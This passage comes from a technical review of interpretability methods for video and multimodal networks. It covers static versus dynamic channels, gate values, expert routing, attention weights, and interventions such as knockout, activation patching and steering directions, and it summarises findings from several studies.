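The extended version, *Quantifying and Learning Static vs. Dynamic Information in Deep Spatiotemporal Networks* (Kowal, Siam and colleagues, 2022), compares the same two networks trained on different datasets. Diving48 contains dives that can differ by a single rotation or flip, and its creators intended it to require long-term motion. Something-Something-v2 (SSv2) contains actions such as moving something from left to right or from right to left. The last two columns below show average correlations calculated from the published percentages by inverting the layer-wise formula.

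| Training data | Pathway trained alone | Dynamic (%) | Static (%) | Implied dynamic correlation | Implied static correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinetics-400 | Slow | 21.4 | 38.4 | 0.37 | 0.95 |
| | Fast | 27.3 | 30.9 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| Diving48 | Slow | 23.1 | 34.0 | 0.38 | 0.77 |
| | Fast | 23.8 | 27.3 | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| SSv2 | Slow | 23.6 | 32.6 | 0.38 | 0.70 |
| | Fast | 28.5 | 23.0 | 0.47 | 0.25 |

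Training on Diving48 did not produce much more dynamic information than training on Kinetics-400, and it produced less in the fast pathway. Kowal and colleagues conclude that SSv2 is a better test of whether a model captures dynamics.

The implied correlations show that training on SSv2 leads to less static information, but not that it leads to more motion information. The slow pathway's dynamic correlation is nearly the same for all three datasets, so its dynamic percentage rises only because its static correlation falls. The fast pathway's dynamic percentage is higher on SSv2 than on Kinetics-400 even though its dynamic correlation is lower. The test videos also differed, since the researchers used repainted videos from SSv2 and Diving48 for the models trained on those datasets and a third source for the Kinetics models. The earlier paper reported higher dynamic percentages for SSv2, 28.2%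 for the slow pathway and 31.6% for the fast one.

A separate experiment supports the conclusion better. The researchers trained and tested both networks on shuffled frames, then compared their accuracy with that of normally trained networks. They kept much more of their accuracy on Diving48 and Kinetics-400 than on SSv2. Because these networks were trained on shuffled videos, the test avoided the unfamiliar jumps between frames that complicate an ordinary shuffling test. The result shows how much a network can learn about each dataset without frame order, not what a normally trained network uses. It also doesn't show that a single frame is enough to identify a dive, since a shuffled video still shows the diver in every position.

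### Branches that don't stay separate

The same measurements also cover networks that outline moving objects in video, with one branch for images and another for optical flow. One of them, RTNet, passes information between the branches in both directions. Kowal and colleagues say these connections are probably why its motion branch became more static in the deeper layers.

Training designed to separate a network's branches may not keep static information out of the dynamic one. Kobayashi and colleagues trained a version of TimeSformer with a static and a dynamic branch. The static branch received shuffled videos or one repeated frame. One penalty discouraged statistical dependence between the two branches' features, and another discouraged the dynamic branch from encoding the scene. In the version that relied least on the background, the dynamic branch still identified about 49% of actions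 when the person was erased, compared with 62% for the ordinary model. That version's accuracy on full videos was 73.9%, down from the ordinary model's 80.9%. The version with the least dependence between its branches relied more on the background, so reducing dependence didn't guarantee a dynamic branch free of static information.

### Newer video models

No known study applies the unit metric to current video transformers or video language models. Recent studies have used other methods, such as linear probes. In *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (2026), probes recovered the direction of time with 73.1% accuracy from a model's vision encoder but only 53.0% from layer 26 of its language model. The researchers link this loss to the model's tendency to describe reversed videos as if they were playing forwards. They caution that the later layers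 may still hold the information in a form that a linear probe can't read, and that the probes at the two stages received differently structured inputs.

### Dynamic channels and the final decision

A network can encode motion in many channels without using them to classify the action. In the four-channel example, if the last layer gives channel B a weight of zero for every action, B still counts as a dynamic channel but has no effect on the prediction. Correlation also doesn't depend on scale, so a channel whose activation barely varies counts as much as one whose activation varies a lot.

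Removing channels tests more directly whether a network uses them. Kowal and colleagues set channels in the last layer of a SlowFast network to zero and measured its accuracy on SSv2. Removing 70% of the dynamic channels lowered accuracy by 5% more than removing the same share of static ones. The network therefore relied somewhat more on its dynamic channels than on its static ones.

They also showed that the number of dynamic channels can change greatly with little effect on accuracy. Their training method, StaticDropout, repeatedly estimates which channels carry static information and preferentially switches those off, to make the network rely more on motion. The table gives results for a 50-layer network on SSv2. The dropout rate is the fraction of channels switched off at a time.

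| Training | Dynamic channels (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No dropout | 10.7 | 54.18 |
| Ordinary random dropout | 18.2 | 54.55 |
| StaticDropout, rate 0.1 | 56.9 | 55.19 |
| StaticDropout, rate 0.3 | 53.6 | 54.55 |
| StaticDropout, rate 0.5 | 80.0 | 54.01 |

The share of dynamic channels rose more than sevenfold between the first row and the last, while accuracy hardly changed. Networks with similar accuracy can therefore reach their answers in different ways. Networks trained with StaticDropout lost more accuracy on shuffled frames than the others did, so their answers depended more on frame order.

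## Reading gate values and attention weights

Some multimodal networks compute a number, called a gate, that scales how much of each stream passes to the next stage. A stream's effect on the answer also depends on what the gate scales and on what later layers do with the result, so the gate value alone doesn't measure the stream's contribution. Gates are easy to read, though, and researchers sometimes treat their values as contributions. *Gated Multimodal Learning for Interpretable Property Energy Performance Prediction* (2026), for example, uses gate weights to compare what tabular, text and spatial data contribute to a building's predicted energy rating.

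### Gated multimodal units

Arevalo, Montes-y-Gómez and colleagues (2017), in *Gated Multimodal Units for Information Fusion*, predicted film genres from posters and plot summaries, using a gate that the network recalculates for each film:

$$h_v = \tanh(W_v x_v) \qquad\qquad h_t = \tanh(W_t x_t)$$
$$z = \sigma(W_z [x_v, x_t]) \qquad\qquad h = z \odot h_v + (1-z) \odot h_t$$

Here $x_v$ and $x_t$ are the features of the poster and the plot, and each $W$ is a matrix of learned weights. The function $\sigma$ keeps the gate $z$ between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors element by element, so each element of the output $h$ has its own gate value. A value near 1 passes mostly image content, and a value near 0 passes mostly text content.

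The researchers first tested the unit on artificial data in which one input was informative and the other was random. The gate's value had a correlation of 1 with the variable that determined which input was informative, even though the network never received that variable. So a gate can learn to follow the useful stream, at least when the other contains only noise.

For real films, Arevalo and colleagues selected gates whose values were closely related to the model's predictions and counted how often these favoured the poster or the plot. The gates generally favoured the plot, but they favoured the poster for animation and family films. They say this is consistent with how well each input predicts those genres on its own. That is true of animation, where the F-score was 0.61 from posters and 0.43 from plots, but not of family films (0.46 and 0.50). Single-input scores also measure how informative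 each input is, not how much the combined model relies on it.

### Why a gate value is not a share of influence

Suppose a gate gives the image a weight of 0.9 and the text a weight of 0.1, but the text's content is much larger.

| | Gate | Content | Amount passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Text | 0.1 | 3 | 0.30 |

A gate value alone doesn't show how much each modality contributes, because the contribution also depends on the size of the content the gate multiplies. Suppose the gate weights the image at 0.9 and the text at 0.1, while the image content is 0.1 and the text content is 3. The image then contributes 0.09 and the text 0.30, so the text supplies 77% of the result. In a gated multimodal unit, tanh keeps all content between −1 and 1, but the same problem can occur with image content of 0.03 and text content of 0.9.

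The text can also change the answer without contributing any content, because the network computes the gate from both inputs. Suppose the image's content is 0.8 and the text's is 0. If one caption sets the image's gate to 0.9 and another sets it to 0.1, switching from the first caption to the second lowers the output from 0.72 to 0.08, even though all the content comes from the image.

Gate values are also hard to interpret when the streams mix before they reach the gate. *PQFA* (2026) describes a genre classifier for the same film dataset, in which the poster and plot exchange information before the gate combines them. For most films, the average gate value leaned slightly towards the image side. Yet replacing the plot with an empty string for 90% of the test films lowered the F-score from 68.28 to 36.96, while blanking 90% of the posters lowered it only to 64.19. The paper attributes this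 to the plot having already influenced both sides of the gate. Some of the loss may come from how the network handles an empty string, since a simpler version of the classifier fell to 27.78, below the 32.63 of a model that used posters alone. Even so, the gate values did not show how much the classifier depended on the text.

Some researchers include this caution when they report gate values. *Semantic Context-aware mOdality fUsion Transformer (SCOUT)* (2026), which describes a model that writes pathology reports, gives an average gate share of about 0.5–0.6 for small patches of the tissue image. It warns that the shares are not causal explanations of individual predictions.

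### Flamingo's fixed gates

In Flamingo, a model for images, video and text, the gates don't depend on the input at all. Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues (2022), in *Flamingo*, inserted new layers into a language model whose own weights they kept fixed. The new layers use cross-attention, which lets the text tokens take in content from the visual tokens. If $y$ is the state of the text tokens and $x$ the visual tokens, the gated step is

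$$y' = y + \tanh(\alpha)\,\text{CrossAttention}(y, x)$$

Each new layer has its own learned number $\alpha$, which starts at 0. Since $\tanh(0) = 0$, the model initially behaves exactly like the original language model, and visual content affects its output only once training moves $\alpha$ away from 0. A second gate of the same kind controls the small network that follows the cross-attention, as *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) explains.

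After training, $\alpha$ is the same for every picture and question, so it can't show which input determined a particular answer. It isn't a reliable way to rank the layers either. Alayrac and colleagues observed that the gates tended to be larger in deeper layers, but cautioned that the size of the activations before the gate may also vary with depth.

### Expert routing

A mixture-of-experts model has several parallel subnetworks, called experts, and a router that weights them for each input. If $f$ is the input to this part of the network and $E_k$ is expert $k$, then

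$$w = \operatorname{softmax}(W_r f + b_r) \qquad\qquad \text{output} = \sum_k w_k E_k(f)$$

In many large models, a router runs only the few experts with the highest weights. Experts can specialise in images or text without anyone assigning them a modality. *MoEMB* (2026) reports that most active experts in a model's early layers handled mainly images or mainly text, but that this separation faded in deeper layers. Even in the early layers, sending an image token to an "image expert" mostly shows that the router recognised an image token, not that the token affected the answer.

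The weights are more informative when designers assign each expert a particular stream. For instance, *InstMoE* (2026) reports that a router for judging sentiment in videos gave the text expert an average weight of 0.457 for strongly negative clips. As in the gate example, however, the weights can mislead because an expert with a low weight may have a large output. *Tackling Multimodal Learning Challenges with Mixture-of-Expert* (2026), a survey of such models, also notes that routing scores need not match the benefit of activating another expert.

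Routing can also change considerably with no clear change in accuracy. Hussamuddin and Fayyaz (2026), in *Routing Collapse in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts*, trained a network with seven experts to recognise emotions from text, speech and body movements. They measured the effective number of experts, which is 1 if a single expert receives all the weight and 7 if all receive equal weight. It was 1.88 in the basic network and 3.25 when the modalities exchanged information before reaching the experts. Average accuracy was 66.5% in the basic network and 67.8% with the exchange, a difference well within the variation between training runs. The study was small and could rule out only gains of more than about seven points. The exchange changed the input to both the experts and the router, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of routing.

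### Attention as a gate

Transformers have an implicit gate in every attention layer. To update a token, the layer compares the token's query vector $q$ with a key vector $k_j$ for each available token $j$, and uses the results to weight the value vectors $v_j$:

$$a_j = \frac{e^{q \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_i e^{q \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d}}} \qquad\qquad o = \sum_j a_j v_j$$

Here $d$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors. The weights $a_j$ are positive and sum to 1, so giving more weight to the image tokens leaves less for the text. A layer contains several attention heads, each of which does this calculation with its own learned parameters.

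The attention share of the image is the sum of $a_j$ over the image tokens. Investigators often measure it at the last input token, where the model produces its answer. For a model with $L$ layers of $H$ heads, the average share is

$$A_{\text{image}} = \frac{1}{LH}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\;\sum_{j \in \text{image}} a_j^{(l,h)}$$

This average can hide differences between heads. If one head has an image share of 0.9 and another has 0.1, the average is 0.5, the same as for two heads that each have a share of 0.5. The model's answer might depend on only one of the two heads.

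A modality's attention share also depends on how many tokens it has. With 576 image tokens and 64 text tokens, a head that weights every token equally has an image share of 90%, although it does not favor image tokens. Attention shares also have the same weaknesses as explicit gates. A token with a high weight may have a small value vector, and in later layers a text token may carry content from the image.

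### The debate over attention as explanation

Researchers were debating what attention weights show before large multimodal models were common. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested models on a range of language tasks and found that attention weights often did not correlate with gradient-based measures of importance, which estimate how much the output changes when an input changes slightly. They also found very different attention weights that led to equivalent predictions.

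Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the conclusion depends on what counts as an explanation, and that a fair test must consider the whole model. They proposed four tests for recurrent networks, an older design that processes text in sequence:

- replace the learned weights with equal ones, to check whether the task needs attention at all
- compare training runs with different random seeds, to find how much the weights normally vary
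- transfer the weights to a simpler model, to check whether they carry useful information about the words
- train a whole new model to give the same predictions with different attention

The alternative weights did poorly when transferred to the simpler model, so Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that the earlier work had not ruled out attention as an explanation.

The reply is right that finding alternative weights with the same prediction doesn't prove the original weights were irrelevant, since a model can reach the same prediction in more than one way. But attention weights don't measure reliance directly, because they come from a single run with the inputs unchanged. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) similarly argues that people who want to know which inputs mattered should use methods designed to measure input importance.

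### Perception against prior knowledge

*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues, June 2026) found that attention shares can reveal how some models choose between sources of information, but not how others do. The study showed five open models pictures of objects in the wrong colour, such as a blue strawberry, and asked what colour the object was in the picture and what colour it usually is. The models often answered the second question with the colour in the picture, and their accuracy on it was only 17.7% to 55.7%.

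To study how the models switched between the two answers, the researchers kept only the pictures for which a model answered both questions correctly. They copied each attention head's output from the run with one question into the run with the other and measured how much the answer shifted. They then set the outputs of the most influential heads to zero. The table shows how often this changed the answer to the competing colour.

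| Model | Pictures | Heads removed | "Usual colour" answers changed (%) | "Colour here" answers changed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 73 | 9 | 84.9 | 1.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 212 | 21 | 68.4 | 2.4 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 80 | 24 | 75.0 | 7.5 |
| PaliGemma 3B | 121 | 8 | 95.9 | 0.8 |
| PaliGemma 10B | 177 | 12 | 88.7 | 1.7 |

Zeroing a head's output can impair a network overall, but the small changes in the last column make that an unlikely explanation here. The models needed these heads mainly to answer from prior knowledge.

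In the Qwen and LLaVA-NeXT models, the important heads gave the image a share of attention that was on average 0.19 to 0.24 higher when the question was about the picture. In PaliGemma, the important heads had image shares of 0.5 to 0.9 for both questions, with almost no average shift, even though removing them changed the most answers. Lietzow and colleagues conclude that these heads act through differences in the content they take from the tokens. An investigator who compared only attention shares would have found little sign of the switch in PaliGemma.

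Even where attention moved to the text, the text didn't contain the answer. The word "red" isn't in the question about strawberries, so the model must have supplied it from knowledge stored in its weights. The text can therefore receive a high share of attention even when neither input contains the answer.

The researchers describe following the picture as the default and using prior knowledge as an override. Another experiment, in which they selected heads by changing the picture and keeping the question fixed, weakens that contrast somewhat. Removing those heads changed up to 40.6% of the answers about the colour in the picture, so in some models those answers also depend on particular heads, though less strongly. The main pattern also held beyond colour, in other strange scenes such as a snowplough clearing sand, but with only 17 to 33 examples per model. In those scenes, removing the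 important heads changed 38.1–59.3% of answers from prior knowledge and 3.7–14.3% of answers from the picture.

### Replacing a gate's value

An investigator can test a gate directly by changing its value in a trained network. *Backbone-Conditional Behavior of Modality Gating in Multi-Modal Prostate MRI Segmentation* (Shu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) did this with 30 networks that outline prostate cancers using three types of MRI scan. Half used nnU-Net, a convolutional network, and half used Mamba, which processes its input as a sequence. The average gate weights were similar, at 0.52, 0.26 and 0.22 for nnU-Net and 0.47, 0.30 and 0.23 for Mamba. But the weights varied about eleven times as much from patient to patient in the Mamba networks as in the nnU-Net networks.

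The researchers then replaced each patient's gate weights with the average from the training data. This made almost no difference to the nnU-Net networks, but it worsened the outlines in all 15 Mamba networks, whose overlap scores fell by an average of 0.043 on a scale from 0 to 1. Gates of the same design had therefore learned to adapt to each patient in the Mamba networks but had become constant in the nnU-Net networks.

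This test shows whether changes in the gate matter, but not whether each scan does, because a network with a constant gate could still rely heavily on any of the three scans. Both types of network gave the highest weight to the T2-weighted scan, although Shu and colleagues say the other two carry the main signs of significant cancer.

A learned gate may also add little to accuracy. *Mitigating Strong-Modality Collapse in Multimodal Learning via Inverted Asymmetric Fusion* (2026) reports results for a learned gate and for equal weights on text, audio and video. On the MultiHuSE dataset, accuracy was 74.7% with the learned gate and 74.9% with equal weights. On UR-FUNNY, it was 70.7% with the learned gate and 69.4% with equal weights.

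Gates can change when an investigator removes an input, which complicates removal tests. *Segregate, Refine, Integrate* (2026) reports that removing the video from a sentiment model made its visual gates close and its audio gates open. The measured effect of removing the video therefore includes the model's adjustment to its absence. *Before Fusion, Ask What to Keep* (2026) trains the scores behind each gate to match how much the model's error grows without that modality, but the final gate can still learn other values.

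### From a gate value to a test

A gate value can still be the first step in finding out what drove a decision. The next step is to weight it by the size of what passes through. If the output of a gated multimodal unit feeds a linear layer with weights $u$ for an answer, that answer's logit is

$$\ell = u \cdot (z \odot h_v) + u \cdot ((1-z) \odot h_t) + b$$

The first term is the image side's contribution and the second is the text side's. Both account for the gate, the size of the content and the weight the last layer gives it. To compare competing answers, an investigator needs the difference between their logits. For attention, the corresponding quantity is each token's value vector multiplied by its attention weight and by the head's output weights. If more nonlinear layers follow, these contributions no longer add up exactly to the effect on the answer.

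The investigator should then force the gate open or shut and run the rest of the network. In the earlier example, the image passed on 0.09 and the text 0.30. Suppose the network answers "yes" when the total is above 0.2. Removing the image's part leaves 0.30, so the answer stays "yes", but removing the text's part leaves 0.09, and the answer becomes "no". The text therefore decided this case, despite its gate of 0.1.

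To shut out the image here, the investigator should remove its term and leave the text's weight at 0.1, rather than set $z$ to 0. The two gates always sum to 1, so setting $z$ to 0 would raise the text's weight to 1 and its contribution from 0.30 to 3. Later layers may respond oddly to a zero, so another option is to replace the image's term with its average over other examples. The equivalent in an attention layer is to block attention between chosen tokens, which is called attention knockout.

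Forcing a gate tests only what passes through it. To include the text's influence on the gate, the investigator can swap the input text and run the model twice, once with the gate held at its original value and once with the gate free to change. In the example with two captions, the output stays at 0.72 when the gate is held and falls to 0.08 when it is free, so the caption affected the output only by controlling how much of the image passed through. If the streams mix before the gate, as in *PQFA*, holding the gate no longer separates the two modalities, but swapping the original text or image still measures the effect of that input.

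## Intervening on the internal paths between modalities

Most transformers have no explicit gate to force open or shut, but an investigator with access to the weights can read and overwrite any internal state. The investigator can read the states to see what the model encodes about each stream, and overwrite them to test which of that information the model uses.

### Reading internal states

A transformer keeps a vector for each token and updates it layer by layer. If $h_i^l$ is the vector of token $i$ after layer $l$, then

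$$h_i^l = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^l + f_i^l$$

where $a_i^l$ is what the layer's attention heads add, and $f_i^l$ is what its feed-forward network adds. The feed-forward network processes each token separately, so content from a picture or recording can reach the other tokens only through attention.

A linear probe classifies the state $h_i^l$ of token $i$ at layer $l$ using $\operatorname{softmax}(Wh_i^l + b)$. Because the probe learns its own $W$ and $b$, it needs a control. In *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models*, Song, Lepori and Pavlick (2026) tested whether a probe could tell from an object's image tokens that the question was about that object. They gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B the question before the picture. Probe accuracy began near chance and peaked in the middle and late layers. When they replaced the question with a description or an empty prompt, accuracy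 stayed at chance in every layer, so the probe had not simply learned the answer from the pictures alone.

The logit lens needs no training, because it scores words with the model's own output matrix $W_U$:

$$z_i^l = W_U h_i^l$$

If the top word at one position in a recording is "siren", the state there probably encodes a siren. But the model learned $W_U$ for the states of its last layer, so meaningless words from an earlier layer don't prove that the information is missing.

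### Changing internal states

Attention knockout stops chosen tokens from taking in content from others. If $T$ is the set of tokens to block and $S$ is the set they may no longer attend to, the investigator adds a mask $M$ to the attention scores:

$$\operatorname{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}} + M\right)V, \qquad M_{ij} = -\infty \;\text{ if } i \in T \text{ and } j \in S$$

The rest of the mask stays the same. Since $e^{-\infty} = 0$, the blocked tokens get no weight, and the other weights increase so that they still sum to 1. Suppose a token gives 0.5 of its attention to the video, 0.1 to the sound and 0.4 to the text. Blocking the video also doubles the other two weights, to 0.2 for the sound and 0.8 for the text.

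Information blocked at one layer can often cross at the next, so researchers usually block several neighbouring layers at once. *Instruction Anchor* (2026), which examines how instructions determine the modality a model follows, uses windows of three layers.

Head scaling multiplies the output of one attention head by a number $\alpha$. A value of 1 leaves the output unchanged, and a value of 0 removes it. Values above 1 amplify the output, and negative values reverse its sign.

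Activation patching copies an internal state from one run of the model into another. Suppose a recording says "three cats" in one run and "five cats" in the other, and the log-odds of the answer "three" are 3 and −3. The investigator copies one head's output from the "three" run into the "five" run, and the log-odds rise from −3 to 1.5. The share of the difference that the copied state restores is

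$$\frac{1.5 - (-3)}{3 - (-3)} = 0.75$$

so this head's output is enough to carry most of the difference between the two recordings. Patching is less artificial than setting a head to zero, because the model did produce the copied state, although for another input.

### Sounds that don't belong to the video

Selvakumar, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?*, combined several of these tools to find out why models describe sounds that aren't in a recording. They used 500 video clips from AudioCaps, a dataset with human descriptions of the sounds. They kept the original sound in half the clips and gave the other half a soundtrack whose description had little in common with the picture. For example, they paired a video of a bird on a wire with the sound of a man talking beside running water.

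The main model was Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, which takes text, video and sound. A separate language model scored Qwen's descriptions of the clips against reference captions for the sound and the video. These scores had a correlation with human ratings of 0.82 for sound and 0.73 for video.

The descriptions of sound scored 60% on the matching clips and 23% on the mismatched ones. The researchers then applied the logit lens to the audio tokens. In the last five layers, many tokens decoded to words for the source of a sound, such as "drill", "engine" or "horse", sometimes in Chinese. These words scored 61.4% for how well they covered the sounds in the recording. The model had therefore encoded many sounds that it left out of its descriptions.

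The gap between 23% and 61.4% probably overstates this failure. The judge marked descriptions down for sounds that weren't in the recording, whereas the internal score measured only coverage. The internal score also used words taken from every audio token, which gave it many chances to include the right one.

The attention weights suggested that the model hardly used the audio after the early layers. Audio tokens received 40–50% of the generated words' attention in the first few layers and almost none afterwards, while the video's share rose to 20–40% in the deeper layers. To test this, Selvakumar and colleagues blocked the generated words' attention to the audio or the video in nine adjacent layers at a time. They prompted the model to describe either the video or the audio. The table gives approximate changes in performance.

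| Clips | Model describes | Audio blocked | Video blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | Picture | No clear loss | 10% loss |
| Matching | Sound | 10% loss | 10% loss |
| Mismatched | Picture | No loss | 40% loss in the last layers |
| Mismatched | Sound | Up to 50% loss in the last layers | 50% recovery in the last layers |

On matching clips, the model can use either the picture or the sound, so blocking one does little harm. On mismatched clips, blocking the audio late in the model reduced relative performance by up to about half, even though the audio received almost no attention at that stage. Attention shares were therefore a poor guide to reliance, as with PaliGemma in the previous section. An average close to zero can hide strong attention from the few words that name a sound. The researchers also measured attention while the model described both picture and sound, and the balance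 may differ when it describes only the sound.

Blocking the video in the last layers improved the descriptions of sound, recovering about 50% of relative performance and bringing them close to the level for matching clips. Selvakumar and colleagues conclude that vision actively suppresses audio. The knockout shows that the video was harming these descriptions, but not how. The video could weaken the audio's contribution, or leave it intact and outweigh it with a competing answer. Blocking the video would help in both cases, and it also shifts some attention to the audio.

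Two other models gave similar results. On mismatched clips, the internal states of MiniCPM-o 2.6 scored 75.4% and its descriptions 22.1%, compared with 59.9% and 34.1% for VideoLLaMA 2.1. Blocking the video greatly improved VideoLLaMA's descriptions of sound but helped MiniCPM's less. In MiniCPM, information may cross between the streams over more layers than the nine-layer window covers.

To investigate where the visual preference comes from, the researchers compared Qwen2.5-Omni with its vision-language base model, Qwen2.5-VL, which received the video without sound. At each step, they gave Qwen2.5-VL the instruction and the words Qwen2.5-Omni had written so far, then checked how highly it ranked the word Qwen2.5-Omni wrote next. Among words describing sounds, 66.06% were the base model's first choice, 19.30% were its second or third, and 14.63% ranked lower. In one clip, the video showed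 a helicopter, while the soundtrack contained a crying baby and a child speaking. Qwen2.5-Omni reported a "clear and distinct" helicopter, in line with the base model's predictions. It also correctly mentioned a child speaking, where its words differed from those predictions. A second pair of models, InternOmni and its base InternVL, agreed slightly more often.

This comparison makes the sound seem less important than it may be. In half of the clips, the sound matched the picture, so it could often be guessed from the silent video. The base model also saw the preceding words, so once Qwen2.5-Omni had written "a baby", a model without sound could guess "crying". The result shows that the two models use similar wording, but not that 85% of the sound descriptions came from the picture. Selvakumar and colleagues tentatively suggest that the preference comes from training dominated by visual data.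 They note that they studied only open models and mainly sounds other than speech.

### Captions that contradict the picture

In *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*, Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025) investigated whether a model that reports the wrong modality has failed to encode the right one. They paired pictures with false captions, such as a photo of a dog captioned "A photo of a cat", and asked the model either what was in the image or what the caption said. The question names the modality, so each conflict has a correct answer. They tested four models with about 7 billion parameters on five datasets.

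InstructBLIP and LLaVA-OneVision lost far more accuracy on questions about the caption than on questions about the image. Qwen2.5-VL was fairly balanced on most datasets, but on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain very small pictures, it often gave the caption's answer when asked about the image.

Hua and colleagues used probes to test two explanations. On Pascal VOC, a set of everyday photographs, probes could recover the labels of both the picture and the caption with high accuracy after the early layers. Another probe, trained to tell whether the picture and caption agreed, approached 100% accuracy in the last layers. The models had therefore encoded both inputs and the conflict between them.

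The researchers then tested whether one modality was more prominent in the internal states. They grouped the states into clusters without using any labels, and measured how well the clusters matched the picture labels and the caption labels. Their measure, V-Measure, ranges from 0 to 1. The clustering gap is

$$\text{gap} = V_{\text{requested modality}} - V_{\text{other modality}}$$

For Qwen2.5-VL on Pascal VOC, the gap was 0.57 for questions about the image and 0.50 for questions about the caption, so the states regrouped according to which input the question was about. On CIFAR-100, the gap was −0.28 for the image and 0.81 for the caption, because the states grouped by caption in both cases. Across all models, datasets and question types, the last-layer gap correlated with accuracy at $r = 0.94$.

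The gap predicts the model's behaviour well, but it doesn't show what causes that behaviour. The last layer feeds directly into the output, so its states may group by caption because the model is about to repeat the caption.

### Router heads and promotion heads

To look for a cause, Hua and colleagues scaled the attention heads of Qwen2.5-VL one at a time. They used 100 conflicting pairs from Pascal VOC, asked about both the image and the caption, and varied $\alpha$ from −10 to 10 at the last token of the prompt. They found two types of head:

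- A router head promotes whichever modality the question asks about. As $\alpha$ fell, the model tended to choose between the two answers at random.
- A promotion head always favours one modality. Amplifying an image promotion head, for instance, makes the model name the picture even when the question is about the caption.

The researchers then amplified one head of each kind tenfold and tested the model on all five datasets. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

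| Dataset | Question about | Unchanged | Router head | Image head | Caption head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC | Image | 91.7 | 95.2 | 96.3 | 73.5 |
| | Caption | 86.0 | 92.3 | 55.0 | 96.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Image | 34.5 | 44.5 | 47.5 | 24.8 |
| | Caption | 98.3 | 98.1 | 90.5 | 99.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | Image | 31.4 | 40.6 | 41.5 | 24.5 |
| | Caption | 98.4 | 97.5 | 89.0 | 98.8 |
| ImageNet100 | Image | 88.3 | 91.3 | 92.7 | 70.2 |
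| | Caption | 86.6 | 88.3 | 68.0 | 95.2 |
| CUB-Color | Image | 59.4 | 60.8 | 63.1 | 40.3 |
| | Caption | 78.1 | 73.2 | 43.5 | 95.6 |

Both promotion heads had the expected effect on every dataset, but the router head transferred less well. On the two CIFAR sets, it raised accuracy on questions about the image by 9 to 10 points, though the model still got more than half of them wrong. On CUB-Color, a dataset about bird colours, it lowered accuracy on questions about the caption by 4.9 points. Hua and colleagues suggest that this may be because the model is poor at recognising these colours, but that doesn't readily explain a loss on caption questions. The clustering gap for these questions rose slightly even as accuracy fell, which is further evidence that the gap doesn't control the answer.

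The researchers chose heads partly by how much amplifying them improved performance, and a head amplified tenfold may do things it doesn't do at normal strength. The table therefore shows that these heads can change which modality the model reports, but not how much they contribute to an ordinary decision.

### Visual evidence against stored knowledge

A picture can also contradict what a model learned in training. In *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2025) showed LLaVA-NeXT-7B and Gemma3-12B strange scenes, each with an unfinished sentence. Given only the text "The wolf is howling at the", LLaVA-NeXT assigned "moon" a probability of 78%. Adding a picture of a wolf howling at the sun lowered the probability of "moon" to 17%, while "sun" had 26%.

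The researchers applied the logit lens to each attention head's output at the last token to find the 20 heads that most favoured the usual answer and the 20 that most favoured the answer shown in the picture. They then multiplied the first group's attention to the text by $1 + \lambda$ and the second group's attention to the image by $1 - \lambda$. A positive $\lambda$ therefore gives stored knowledge more influence relative to the picture, and a negative $\lambda$ does the reverse.

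Before the intervention, LLaVA-NeXT preferred the usual answer in 27% of cases. The intervention could raise this to 74% or lower it to 16%. It raised Gemma3's rate to 83%, from a baseline that the paper gives as 24% in one place and 18% in another. The same change to 100 random heads had little effect, so the result depended on which heads the researchers changed.

The heads that favoured the picture also showed where the contradictory evidence was. When the researchers zeroed the image patches that these heads attended to most, LLaVA-NeXT returned to the usual answer in up to about 80% of cases. Zeroing the same number of random patches made little difference.

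Tests of behaviour alone can't settle whether models handle conflicts by a separate path, but a further control by Ortu and colleagues provides some evidence. They reduced the picture-favouring heads' attention to the image on POPE, a benchmark that tests whether models can tell if an object is present. Accuracy didn't change in either model, although removing the image altogether reduced it to chance. They conclude that the models use these heads specifically for conflicts. If so, a cue-conflict test may partly measure a mechanism that does little when the inputs agree. But other heads could have supplied the same information on POPE, so the control doesn't prove that these heads are normally inactive.

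### A direction that controls reliance on vision

In *Seeing or Knowing?* (July 2026), Li, Li and colleagues looked for a single direction in a model's internal state that controls whether the model follows the picture or its stored knowledge. They first checked whether the visual evidence survives inside the model. Three open models scored close to zero on pictures of animals with the wrong number of legs. The researchers trained an image generator to redraw ordinary pictures from the models' last-layer image tokens, then gave it the tokens for the altered animals. Human annotators found the altered number of legs in 93.4% to 97.8% of the redrawn pictures.

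Li and colleagues conclude that the models perceive the evidence but fail to use it. However, a generator can redraw five legs without representing the number five, so the tokens may preserve the appearance of the legs even if the model never counted them. That would be a different failure from counting correctly and then answering from stored knowledge.

To find the direction, the researchers used pairs of prompts with the same picture and question. One prompt told the model to consider only the image and the other told it to ignore the image. Activation patching located a narrow band of layers where the choice between picture and knowledge took place. The researchers then learned a vector $u$ of length 1 such that copying only the part of the state along $u$ from one run to the other also transferred the answer. With $u$ in hand, they could drop the instruction and set that part to a constant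 $c$:

$$\tilde h = (I - uu^\top)h + c\,u$$

If $h = (2, 5)$, $u = (1, 0)$ and $c = -3$, the new state is $(-3, 5)$. Only the part along $u$ changes. Changing $c$ can switch the model between relying on the picture and relying on its own knowledge.

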